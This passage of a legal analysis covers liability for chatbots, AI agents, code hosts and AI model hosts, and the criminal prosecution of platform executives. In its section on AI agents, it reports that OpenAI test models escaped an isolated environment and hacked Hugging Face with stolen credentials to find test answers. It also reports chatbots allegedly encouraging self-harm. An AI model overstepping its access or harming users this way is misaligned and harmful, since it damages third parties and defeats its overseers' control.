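A company might also argue that its model only recombines what other people wrote in its training data or in the pages it retrieves. That argument works for a passage the model repeats word for word, but it is much weaker for an invented accusation, since no earlier author made it. Goldman's blog suggests reading *Bouck* as making the same distinction, with Section 230 covering copied material but not new text.

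The prompt can matter a great deal later in a case. Someone who asks for a libel and then publishes it is liable for publishing it. And if the only person who sees the assistant's answer already knows it is false, the programmer's reputation has hardly suffered.

### Chatbots, defamation and injury

*Walters v. OpenAI* shows how a company can win without Section 230. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it replied that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling money from a gun rights group. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and soon learned that the claim was false, so the court held that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken it as fact. The court also found that Walters had failed to prove that OpenAI was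 at fault or that he had suffered any loss.

The Munich publishers won on facts that were similar in some ways, partly because they asked the court to order Google to stop making false statements. German law allows such an order without a finding that the company was at fault, whereas Walters wanted damages and had to prove fault. The Munich overviews also carried no warning about errors, and Google showed them to anyone who made the search.

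Cases about physical harm raise harder questions. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule at that stage that they were speech, and let claims for defective design and failure to warn proceed. According to an article on Mondaq, whether the chatbot was a "product" remained an open question, and the parties settled before the court reached the merits.

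*Raine v. OpenAI* has not settled. Adam Raine began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. According to the law firm Tyson & Mendes, his parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged and even instructed him in self-harm. In February 2026, a California court put *Raine* and similar cases under common management. The group had twelve cases at first, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), and 33 by 1 December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

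These families can get past Section 230 more easily than the people who sued social networks, because ChatGPT's answers do not come from other users. They still have to prove causation. In most of the cases the person harmed was the one who used the chatbot, a situation New York's highest court set apart in its Buffalo ruling. One case is closer to Buffalo. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI failed to stop a federal lawsuit over the deaths. OpenAI can still argue that Soelberg's decision to kill broke the causal chain. But the Buffalo families blamed services for showing the gunman other people's posts, while this complaint concerns what OpenAI's own product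 told Soelberg.

State governments have found a way to sue that largely avoids the question of who wrote the chatbot's answers. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that it had claimed its products were safe when they were not (Florida had brought a similar case in June). A company is plainly the author of its own marketing, whatever a court decides about its chatbot. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, compare the complaints to the states' earlier case against Meta. In its complaint, the Florida Department of Legal Affairs also seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

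### When an AI agent acts

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks, such as browsing websites and buying things. The argument that the user is responsible has been more successful in cases about AI agents than it was in *Bouck*.

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. Amazon won a preliminary injunction that barred the assistant from its site. On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction because it found Amazon unlikely to win. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) quotes the court's holding that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers". The court also reached this conclusion under a similar California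 law.

The technical facts make this less obvious. According to the opinion, as extracted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating Amazon's site. Perplexity's model therefore chooses the individual steps, but the user chooses the task, and the assistant works through the user's own browser.

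*Bouck* and the Perplexity ruling are compatible because the two statutes apply different tests. Section 230's test is who helped create a piece of information, which can be several people at once, while the hacking law's test is who accessed a computer. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the issue new and notes that the court limited its decision to the facts before it. The ruling gives little guidance about an agent that does something its user never asked for.

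In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a large model host, apparently to find the answers to a test. No outside user had given them the task. OpenAI was testing how well they could hack, and they got out of an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. According to KQED, the models "were told to hack" but not to break into another company's servers. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets.

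On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. According to the complaint, about 700 agents took part in an attack that lasted roughly two and a half days. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)).

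Bonta's case relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, so he did not have to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack. He alleges that OpenAI itself decided to build and test dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that it made misleading statements about safety. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports and new safeguards OpenAI has published since July.

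The nuisance claim looks like the harder one to prove. A public nuisance must interfere with rights shared by a community or a substantial number of people, and this attack was on one company. Bonta therefore also stresses the danger to critical infrastructure and the wider public. The claim about misleading statements is more conventional, and it could be expensive. California wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 incidents, the two defendants would owe:

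80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

If it instead counted a million people who had relied on OpenAI's promises, the same formula would give $5 billion. California is also asking for the profits from the alleged violations and for court orders that would change how OpenAI works.

The two cases suggest a rough division of responsibility. A company can often blame the user when an agent does what the user asked, but it has no one else to blame when agents it deployed itself go beyond their instructions. Most future disputes will probably fall in between, where a user gives an ordinary instruction and the agent chooses an unlawful way to carry it out.

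### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

A revised EU directive will make it easier for people to claim compensation when software injures them. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly includes software, whether it runs on the user's device or online, and the recitals clarify that this covers AI systems. This settles part of the question that *Garcia* left open, but only for the EU.

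Liability under the directive does not depend on fault. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider any ability it has to keep learning after its release.

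Claimants will rarely know how a model works, so the directive eases the burden of proof. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and the court must presume a defect if the company does not. The court must also presume a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can rebut these presumptions.

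The manufacturer is liable first. For an AI system, that is usually the developer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. An online marketplace can be liable if it makes a trader's product look like its own or fails to identify a responsible company within a month of being asked. The directive does not apply to open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

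The directive covers only some kinds of loss. Suppose the code host's assistant writes a backup program that erases a user's files. The directive covers the destruction of data, so the user can claim for family photographs, but not for files used in their job. If the program steals a password and a thief empties the user's bank account, the directive does not cover the missing money. It also does not cover damage to reputation, and only natural persons can claim, so the Munich publishers could not have used it. It does cover death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, which are the injuries at issue in *Raine*.

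Even in a case like *Raine*, a developer would have one substantial defence. The recitals exclude information as such from the definition of a product. In 2021, under the old directive, the Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product although its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer could argue that a chatbot's dangerous advice is information too. The claimant would reply that the defect is in the software, which should have detected that a user was in danger and stopped. Newspapers do not respond to individual readers, so the claimant has the better argument where the complaint concerns how the chatbot behaved over a long conversation. A single wrong answer to a medical question would be much closer to the newspaper's mistaken advice.

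Companies that released their chatbots before the deadline remain under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software, unless they later modify the chatbots so substantially that they count as new products.

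## Responsibility for hosted code and AI models

Legislators wrote most platform law with posts, pictures and advertisements in mind. A program differs from these because it does something when someone runs it. A libel harms its victim when other people read it, but a password stealer takes no passwords until someone runs it. The same program can also be lawful or unlawful depending on who uses it. A security tester hired by a bank might run a password stealer to test the bank's defences, while a thief might run the same file to rob the bank's customers.

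Other software may also depend on a hosted program. *Code as Content* (Cheng, 2025), a law journal article about the code host GitHub, cites an estimate that 96% of code bases include open-source components, which anyone may use, change and pass on. Deleting a widely used component can break every product built on it, whereas removing a social media post rarely affects other posts.

### Which rules reach a harmful repository

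Programmers keep a project's files and the record of changes to them in a repository. Suppose the password stealer is in a public repository and a victim sues the host in the United States. Section 230 protects the host only for "information" that someone else provided, so the victim might argue that a working program is not information.

Two appeals courts have rejected that argument, according to the Second Circuit's opinion in *United States v. EZ Lynk* (2025). In 2003 the Third Circuit protected America Online after one user posted a hacker's disruptive program in a chatroom and another downloaded it by accident. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit protected Apple over a malicious app in its App Store. The Second Circuit has not decided the question for New York and its neighbours. Elsewhere, the victim would probably lose for the same reason as the programmer libelled in a comment.

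An EU host can leave a reported program up and keep its exemption unless it can readily see that the program is illegal. This is harder when the program also has lawful uses. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise the distribution of hacking tools, but only where the distributor intends someone to commit an offence with them. A host can inspect the code, but the code may not reveal that intention. Instructions in the repository that explain how to sell stolen passwords would make it clear, but the host may still be unable to tell if they describe a tool for testing one's own network.

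The DSA's other duties depend on a platform's size. Cheng classes GitHub as a medium-sized or larger platform, which must run a free complaints system and explain how it recommends material. GitHub reported about 15.5 million developers in the EU in late 2023, and Cheng concludes that GitHub is well below the 45 million users at which the heaviest duties begin. That comparison is rough, because the DSA also counts people who visit a platform without an account.

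GitHub's terms go further than either body of law. They forbid using the site to support an ongoing attack but allow people to publish malicious code for research. GitHub can hide or block an account, or disable a single project, without a court order. According to Cheng, GitHub's policy is to remove as little as possible. It scans automatically for child sexual abuse imagery and terrorist material, and otherwise leaves much of the moderation to maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project. In practice, the victim can get the password stealer removed most quickly by reporting it under these terms.

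If the repository contains copied code, the copyright owner can instead send a notice under Section 512, the American copyright safe harbour. These notices have unusually wide effects on a code host because users routinely "fork" projects, or make their own copies to work on. GitHub says it therefore reviews each case before blocking an account and does not apply an automatic three-strikes rule. A developer who forked a popular project may not know that anyone disputes it, and suspending them would disrupt every other project they maintain.

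### youtube-dl and the ban on circumvention tools

Section 1201 of US copyright law prohibits supplying a tool designed mainly to get around a technical lock on copyrighted works. The supplier can break this rule even if nobody infringes a copyright. The safe harbour for hosts covers claims of copyright infringement, so it may not cover claims under Section 1201. Section 230 probably doesn't protect them either, because it has an exception for intellectual property law.

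In October 2020 the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) used this rule against youtube-dl, an open-source program that downloads videos from YouTube and other sites. GitHub took the project down. According to The Next Web's *GitHub restores popular YouTube downloader three weeks after its takedown* (2020), the RIAA also complained in its notice about the use of songs by artists including Taylor Swift and Justin Timberlake.

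The dispute concerned how YouTube starts a video. For some videos, YouTube's page includes a short program that calculates a number called a signature. The viewer's browser runs the program and sends the number back, and YouTube then begins the stream. The RIAA called this mechanism a "rolling cipher" and considered it a lock. The digital rights group EFF, acting for the developers, replied that youtube-dl runs the same program as any browser and contains no password or secret key. EFF (2020) compared the mechanism to a door with an inscription telling travellers to say "friend" and enter. According to Engadget's *GitHub revamps copyright takedown policy after restoring YouTube-dl*, the group also pointed out that youtube-dl does not decrypt the protected streams of subscription services such as Netflix.

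The RIAA's position was arguable, because a technical protection measure can be weak and still count as one, and YouTube's mechanism does stop an ordinary viewer from saving the file. But GitHub accepted the developers' explanation and restored the project after about three weeks. By then the developers had removed the references to specific videos at GitHub's request, although EFF maintained that including them had never infringed copyright.

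GitHub then changed its procedure. Lawyers and engineers now review every credible circumvention claim that GitHub cannot settle on other grounds. If they can't tell whether a claim is valid, the project stays up. TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims* notes that this review is expensive and that GitHub also has a million-dollar fund to help defend developers.

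The German host Uberspace fared much worse over the same software. It hosted the project's website, which only linked to the program, according to TorrentFreak's *Youtube-dl's Hosting Provider Fights Record Labels' Lawsuit*. Three major labels sued in early 2022, and in March 2023 the Hamburg Regional Court ordered Uberspace to stop hosting the site. The company complied that August, after the labels put up a €20,000 deposit, and a higher court later rejected its appeal, according to Heise's *OLG Hamburg*. Uberspace had argued that the software was not clearly illegal, but the regional court thought the company should have recognized that it was. TorrentFreak's *Court Rejects Appeal of Youtube-dl Hosting Provider 'Uberspace'* reports that, according to the German music industry association, the judgment also established liability for damages.

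The Hamburg rulings show that the legal risk was real, but not that GitHub misjudged its position, because American and German law differ. GitHub could have avoided the risk by leaving youtube-dl offline, as a platform concerned only with legal exposure would have done. Instead, it sided with developers, who are also its customers.

### GitHub's takedowns in 2025

GitHub removed more repositories over copyright complaints in 2025 than in any earlier year. The 2024 figures below come from GitHub's *Transparency Center* and the 2025 figures from TorrentFreak.

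| | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices processed | 2,023 | 2,661 | 32% |
| Repositories taken down | 31,151 | 47,228 | 52% |
| Circumvention claims | 456 | 645 | 41% |

A few complaints can account for a large share of the repositories removed in a year. Almost half of the 2025 removals came in August and November, which TorrentFreak attributes to bulk complaints about projects with many forks. In early 2024, the number of removed projects nearly tripled from one half-year to the next. GitHub's *The nuances and challenges of moderating a code collaboration platform* attributes most of that increase to a single takedown.

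The growth in circumvention claims is also misleading. GitHub received 92 in 2021 and 365 in 2022, after it added questions about circumvention to its complaint form in September 2021. GitHub's *Exploring an increase in circumvention claims in our transparency data* (2024) found that many more people were alleging circumvention, but the company was upholding claims on that ground no faster than before. GitHub's *Developer policy update* attributes the 2025 record to a few very large takedowns.

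GitHub hosted about 518 million projects in 2025 and removed roughly one in 11,000 of them. It says it receives thousands of automated, incomplete or inaccurate notices. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Cox* makes it safer for GitHub to resist doubtful complaints, though TorrentFreak does not expect the company to rewrite its policy.

### EZ Lynk and government enforcement

The US government's case against EZ Lynk, the app store for vehicle software, depends on a statute that sets its own standard of fault. EZ Lynk's system has a phone app, a device that plugs into a car's diagnostic port, and a cloud service where outside technicians store programs called "tunes". Many are "delete tunes", which switch off emission controls. EZ Lynk also gave technicians free software for writing tunes.

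In March 2021 the government sued EZ Lynk and its two founders under the Clean Air Act. That law prohibits selling a vehicle part if one of its principal effects is to defeat emission controls and the seller knows or should know that people use it that way. EZ Lynk argued that other people had written the delete tunes and that its system had no effect on emissions without them.

Section 230 did not end the case, because the Second Circuit inferred from the complaint that EZ Lynk had recruited the makers of delete tunes. The government had also plausibly alleged that drivers widely used the whole system to remove emission controls, so it did not matter that the device was harmless by itself. The complaint described EZ Lynk's support staff helping drivers who had trouble with delete tunes. Staff had also clicked "love" on posts celebrating the results, including one that began "Finally made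 the jump and deleted my 14 Ram 2500". The court held that what these employees knew counted as the company's knowledge.

The phrase "should know" puts platforms at much greater legal risk under this statute than under the rules in *Taamneh* and *Cox*, which require conscious participation or intent. The government needs to prove only that EZ Lynk ought to have noticed what its customers were doing. Losing Section 230 protection therefore matters most when a statute prohibits something specific and sets a low standard of fault.

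In *Sanity Prevails*, an analysis for the privacy group EPIC, McBrien (2025) welcomed the decision and called EZ Lynk's defence one of the industry's "most egregious" recent attempts to stretch Section 230. The court noted that evidence might later refute the government's allegations or put them in a different light.

To find that evidence, the Justice Department demanded that Apple, Google, Amazon and Walmart identify everyone who had downloaded the app or bought the device. Privacy Guides' *DOJ Stopped From Requiring Apple and Google to Hand Over the Data* (June 2026) reported that a court had blocked the demand, which covered about 100,000 people. EZ Lynk's lawyers had argued that the government could investigate whether the product was a defeat device without identifying every user. The company still denies that the product is one.

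### Who answers for insecure code in the EU

Most harmful code contains a programmer's mistake that an attacker later exploits. The EU has assigned responsibility for such mistakes through the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation on the security of digital products, and the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers defective products released after 9 December 2026.

| | Cyber Resilience Act | Product Liability Directive |
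|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Must design the product securely, check the components it uses, fix vulnerabilities and report those that attackers are exploiting | Liable without fault for defects, including those in open-source components it built in |
| Open-source steward | Must have a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report some problems, but cannot be fined | Not liable for software it supplies outside a commercial activity |
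| Contributor | No duties for a project that is not their responsibility | Not liable for unpaid work on non-commercial software |
| Host | No duties for hosting alone, but a distributor's duties if it supplies the software commercially | Not liable for hosting alone, though a marketplace can be liable in some cases |

A steward is an organisation, such as a software foundation, that gives sustained support to particular open-source projects intended for commercial use. GitHub does not become the steward of every project it stores.

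Suppose a volunteer publishes a file-handling component on the code host, and a company builds it into a backup drive that it sells to households. Attackers find a flaw in the component and wipe the drives. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the company should have checked the component before using it. Once it learns of the attack, it has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. It must also fix the flaw and tell the volunteer about it. Under the Product Liability Directive, a family that lost its photographs can claim compensation from the company. The attackers' involvement does not reduce what the company owes, and the volunteer and the host owe nothing.

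The reporting duty took effect on 11 September 2026, and most of the Act's other requirements apply from 11 December 2027. A manufacturer that breaks the main requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Should hosts be liable for open-source code?

Cheng argues that lawmakers have not first asked who can best prevent the harm that code causes. Hosts do not control what users write or decide to upload. If hosting became too expensive, developers might have to go back to the email lists and obscure forums they used before GitHub, which were harder for newcomers to find. Some American bills would remove Section 230 protection from services that sort material by algorithm, and Cheng worries that this would make it hard to find anything on a code host.

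The Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy similarly proposed holding software publishers with market power liable for insecure software, but not open-source developers whose components end up in commercial products. Congress never enacted the proposal, but the EU's two laws assign liability in much the same way.

The argument is strong for accidental flaws. GitHub could not find every mistake in hundreds of millions of projects, whereas the maker of the backup drive chooses its components and earns money from the product. The argument is weaker for malicious code, because the password stealer's victims have no manufacturer to hold responsible, and its author may be anonymous or unable to pay damages. The host doesn't control what users upload, but it can remove the file within minutes of learning that it is malicious.

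Cheng gives the dependence between programs as a reason for caution, but it can also be a reason to act. If a million products use a component, wrongly removing it does great damage, but so does leaving it up after somebody has hidden a password stealer in it. Both dangers are reasons to require hosts to investigate specific reports promptly, roughly as the DSA does, rather than make them liable for everything they store.

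Cheng also concedes that code and speech are hard to separate, since repositories contain comments, documentation and arguments between users. GitHub insists that "code is different", yet it reports all abuse-related restrictions as one total, so outsiders can't tell how many concerned code and how many concerned harassment. Cheng leaves copyright notices out of the analysis because they protect copyright owners rather than the public. This is a considerable omission because GitHub removes many repositories in response to such notices.

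### Hosts of AI models

Hugging Face and Civitai host AI models, which are large files of numbers that a computer uses to produce text or images. Like other software, models have both harmless and harmful uses. Their behaviour is much harder to predict, however, because nobody can work out what a model will do by reading its billions of numbers, as a programmer usually can by reading a program's code.

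In *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, first circulated in 2023, Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale found these hosts unusually difficult to govern because a model can be used to produce illegal material and can also contain illegal material memorised from its training data. The hosts had responded with licences that forbid certain uses, restrictions on access, automated checks and public discussion of their policies. As Cheng notes, a host can also filter a model's inputs or outputs. But a filter on the host's website doesn't affect copies of the model that people have downloaded, and a licence does little to stop someone who intends to break the law.

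Two early controversies show the difficulty. In 2022 a YouTuber uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from a notoriously hateful message board, to Hugging Face, which first limited access and then blocked downloads. Civitai, which specialises in image models, allowed models that imitated real people and others that produced pornography. It banned sexual images of real people, but users could make them by downloading one model of each kind and combining the two on their own computers.

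In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt counted nearly 35,000 downloadable models for imitating identifiable people, downloaded almost 15 million times in total. Of these models, 96% imitated women, and most were on Civitai. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies. That autumn, GitHub, which also hosts some models, proposed rewriting its policy on synthetic media and AI tools to explicitly cover child sexual abuse material and terrorist content.

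Courts have begun to rule on whether AI models contain copies of the works used to train them. In November 2025, a Munich court held in a case against OpenAI that song lyrics memorised by a model were copies. A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled that an image model made by Stability AI was not an "infringing copy", because it did not store the photographs used to train it. If other EU courts follow Munich, a copyright owner could send Hugging Face a notice about a model just as they would about a pirated song. Hugging Face could not delete the copied work alone, so it would have to remove the whole model or contest the claim.

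The EU's AI Act mostly does not make hosts responsible for the models they store. Since August 2025 it has required the developer who releases a new general-purpose model, rather than the host, to have a copyright policy and summarise the training data. Hosts are more exposed to liability when they also run the models they store. Hugging Face and Civitai let visitors use some models on their websites, and it is harder to argue that an image produced there was supplied by another user.

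### Doe v. GitHub and code that the host's own tool writes

GitHub sells Copilot, an AI coding assistant that originally ran on OpenAI's Codex model. In *Doe v. GitHub*, programmers who had published code on the site brought a proposed class action against GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI. They complained that the companies had trained Copilot and Codex on their code and that Copilot reproduced parts of it without crediting them. Section 230 does not cover such claims, and the copyright safe harbour covers material stored at a user's direction, not code that the company's own model writes.

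Open-source licences usually let anyone reuse code as long as they keep the author's name and the licence terms with it. Section 1202(b) of US copyright law prohibits people from removing this information, or distributing copies without it, if they know or should know that doing so will help someone infringe copyright. A court can award between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation, so a tool with millions of users could lead to very large damages.

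In May 2023, Judge Jon Tigar dismissed many of the other claims (Knowing Machines, *Doe 1 v. GitHub*). In June 2024, he also dismissed the Section 1202(b) claims because the programmers had not shown that Copilot produced identical copies of their work. He let them appeal that point immediately (Sinatra, 2024, *How A 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos*). A claim that the companies had broken the open-source licences survived.

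Suppose a programmer publishes a sorting function under her name, and Copilot offers another user the same function with the variables renamed. If Section 1202(b) applies only to identical copies, Copilot has removed nothing, because its slightly different version never carried her name. The programmers object that the statute does not contain the word "identical", and that companies could escape liability if their models made trivial changes. The companies' best reply is that without such a limit, a programmer could claim thousands of dollars whenever a tool produced code that merely resembled hers. Short functions often look alike because there are few sensible ways to write them.

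The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 11 February 2026. Miller and Robertson (2026), in *Developers asking to revive US copyright claim against AI companies*, described the panel as sceptical of the programmers, while Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Suit Over Github, AI Coding Tool Vexes Ninth Circuit* (2026) emphasised the judges' questions about where to draw the line. The court had not ruled by late May, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Doe 1 v. Github*, so Judge Tigar's 2024 dismissal remained in place.

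Cheng suggests that Copilot is not very different from Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers answer one another's questions, because its model depends on code that users have already written. But the two differ in the way that matters most for liability, because no user chooses to leave out the author's name when Copilot produces someone's function. When a Stack Overflow user copies a function without credit, the author can pursue that user, and the forum can remove the answer after a notice.

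## Who can be prosecuted, and who has been

The programmers suing GitHub over Copilot can win damages and court orders, while a prosecutor can seek a conviction and, if the defendant is a person, a prison sentence. Courts have convicted companies, and they have sent people to prison for running online services or writing software that others used to commit crimes. The claim that "no company goes to jail for what its users do" is true in the literal sense that a company can't be imprisoned.

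### How a company commits a crime

A company can act only through people, so the law needs a rule about whose acts count as the company's. Under the US federal rule, even a junior employee's crime can count if it was partly meant to benefit the company. English law instead requires that a senior manager committed the act within the scope of their authority, according to *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026).

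Suppose the code host's security team removes the password stealer, and a support engineer who knows what it does restores it because the thief pays for an expensive subscription. In the United States, the engineer's crime is probably the host's crime too. In England, it is the host's crime only if a senior manager was also involved. The English rule used to be even narrower. In 1971 the House of Lords cleared Tesco over washing powder that one of its supermarkets had sold above the advertised price, because the shop's manager was too junior for his mistakes to count as the company's.

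A court can fine a convicted company, confiscate its assets, put it on probation and order it to build a compliance programme under supervision. Slabe suggests that a court could also make an AI company withdraw a model. Prosecution ended the business of Backpage, a classified advertising site known for its sex advertisements. The US government shut the site down in 2018, and the company pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money.

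Some scholars would abolish corporate criminal liability. Granik, in *The Search for Accountability in Corporate Criminal Law*, cites Stephen Smith, who would rely on stronger civil regulation instead. Granik disagrees and wants both the organisation and the individuals in it held to blame like any other offender. Slabe would keep corporate convictions because damages only move money between two parties, whereas a conviction publicly condemns what the company did. That condemnation will worry a company only if its customers, investors or regulators care about it.

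### Why Section 230 does not stop a federal prosecutor

Section 230 leaves every federal criminal statute in force. If federal prosecutors charge the code host with knowingly helping the password thief, the host cannot defend itself by saying that someone else supplied the file.

States can enforce their criminal laws only where those laws are consistent with Section 230, apart from an exception for sex trafficking and prostitution that Congress added in 2018. In 2016, before that exception existed, California charged Backpage's chief executive and two founders with pimping, but a state judge dismissed the charges because Section 230 protected publishing other people's advertisements. Federal prosecutors, whom Section 230 does not restrict, brought their own case in 2018.

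Private plaintiffs also cannot use the exception for federal crimes. Victims of Hamas attacks argued that it covered their civil suit against Facebook because the suit relied on a criminal statute about terrorism. In 2019 the Second Circuit held that the exception covers only prosecutions.

A federal prosecutor must still prove the crime beyond reasonable doubt, which usually means proving what the defendant knew. Daphne Keller, a Stanford law professor and former Google lawyer, calls knowledge "the key issue" in a New York Times article that The Irish Times republished. Knowledge is hard to prove against executives at TikTok, YouTube, Snap and Meta, who can say their companies remove illegal material and report it to the police. It is just as important in the EU, where the hosting exemption covers criminal liability as well as damages.

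### Prosecutions of executives and developers

The best-known cases had very different results:

| Defendant | Main accusation | Outcome | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felix Somm, CompuServe | Complicity in spreading illegal pornography | Conviction in Germany in 1998, reversed on appeal | Two years, suspended, until the reversal |
| Three Google executives | Unlawful use of personal data | Conviction in Italy in 2010, reversed on appeal | Six months, suspended, until the reversal |
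| Pavel Durov, Telegram | Complicity in users' crimes, and refusing to help investigators | French investigation still open in late July 2026 | None |
| Michael Lacey, Backpage | Facilitating prostitution, and money laundering | Conviction on one laundering count in 2023 | Five years and a $3 million fine |
| Scott Spear and John Brunst, Backpage | Facilitating prostitution, and money laundering | Convictions for both in 2023 | Ten years each |
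| Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill, Samourai Wallet | Knowingly transmitting criminal proceeds | Guilty pleas in 2025 | Five years and four years |
| Alexey Pertsev, Tornado Cash | Money laundering | Conviction in the Netherlands in 2024, under appeal | Five years and four months |
| Roman Storm, Tornado Cash | Money laundering, sanctions evasion and unlicensed money transmission | Conviction on the last count in 2025, with a retrial due on the others | Not yet sentenced by late August 2026 |

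### Executives who had little to do with the material

Felix Somm ran the German subsidiary of CompuServe, the online service that an American court had treated as a distributor in 1991. Its subscribers could reach discussion groups on the American parent company's servers that contained illegal pornography, including images of child abuse. A Munich court held Somm jointly responsible with the parent for failing to block the groups, although by the end of the trial the prosecution wanted an acquittal. The appeal court cleared him in 1999 because he had no technical means of blocking them himself.

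The Google case began in 2006, when teenagers in Turin uploaded a video to Google Video of themselves bullying a disabled boy. Google removed it about two months later, after the police contacted the company. Italian prosecutors charged four Google executives, none of whom had seen the video. A Milan judge acquitted all four of defamation but convicted three of them under privacy law, partly because Google ran the service for profit and had not told users clearly enough about their duties towards the people they filmed. An appeal court reversed the convictions in 2012. In 2013, Italy's highest court agreed that the uploader, not the host, is responsible for the personal data in a video.

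That last argument looks weaker since *Russmedia*, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a marketplace can share responsibility for personal data with its users. But *Russmedia* concerned a company's liability for damages, so it would not show that an executive who had never seen a video was guilty of a crime.

In these cases the defendants were connected to the material almost entirely through their jobs, and the convictions did not last. In another example, reported by The Irish Times, France charged Timothy Koogle, a former chief executive of Yahoo, over Nazi memorabilia for sale on the company's website, and he too was acquitted.

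### Refusing to help investigators

French police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, at Le Bourget airport in August 2024. The preliminary charges include complicity in running a platform that enables illegal transactions by an organised group, which carries a maximum sentence of ten years. Others concern child abuse images and Telegram's failure to give investigators information they requested. Fortune (2024) reports that magistrates released him on bail of €5 million, ordered him to stay in France and made him report to a police station twice a week.

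Telegram replied that it was "absurd" to hold a platform or its owner responsible for other people's abuse of it. That is a good answer to the complicity charges if Durov did not know about the crimes, but a poor one to the charge of refusing information, which concerns something Telegram itself failed to do. To prove that charge, prosecutors have to show that the authorities made a lawful request and that Durov was responsible for the refusal, but not that he knew about any particular drug sale.

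Durov disputes part of this account. According to eNCA's *Telegram boss admits 'seriousness' of French allegations*, he initially told the magistrates that the authorities had failed to alert Telegram to the alleged crimes, even though they knew where he was and had his personal Telegram account. He later said he had "realised the seriousness of all the allegations". Whether investigators sent their requests through the proper channels could therefore matter a great deal at trial.

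Durov has not yet been tried, and the magistrates can still drop the case. On 31 July 2026, RIA Novosti's *Адвокат Дурова ответил на вопрос о расследовании дела во Франции* (2026) reported that his French lawyer had nothing to say about the continuing investigation. Prosecutors in Paris are also investigating X and its owner, Elon Musk, so a ruling on Durov's responsibility would matter beyond Telegram.

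Refusing to cooperate has led to jail much faster elsewhere. In 2016 Brazil briefly imprisoned a Facebook executive who was in the country, because the company had not handed over WhatsApp messages in a drug trafficking investigation. A manager may therefore face a greater immediate risk when the company disobeys an order than when it hosts illegal material.

### Courting criminal customers

Samourai Wallet was a mixer, a service that combines many people's cryptocurrency transactions so that outsiders cannot easily trace the money. People use mixers for ordinary privacy and to hide stolen funds. More than $2 billion passed through Samourai, and prosecutors traced about $237 million of it, less than 12%, to crimes such as drug trafficking and fraud.

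An internet provider with that share of infringing traffic would probably have won under *Cox*, because its service had substantial lawful uses. The founders' messages made their position much worse. IRS's *Founders of Samourai Wallet cryptocurrency mixing service sentenced* (2025) reports that Hill recommended the mixer on a criminal forum to someone who wanted to "clean dirty BTC" (bitcoin). Rodriguez encouraged people who had hacked a social media platform to send their proceeds through it, and he described mixing in a private message as "money laundering for bitcoin". Even under *Cox*, a company is liable for wrongdoing it actively encourages.

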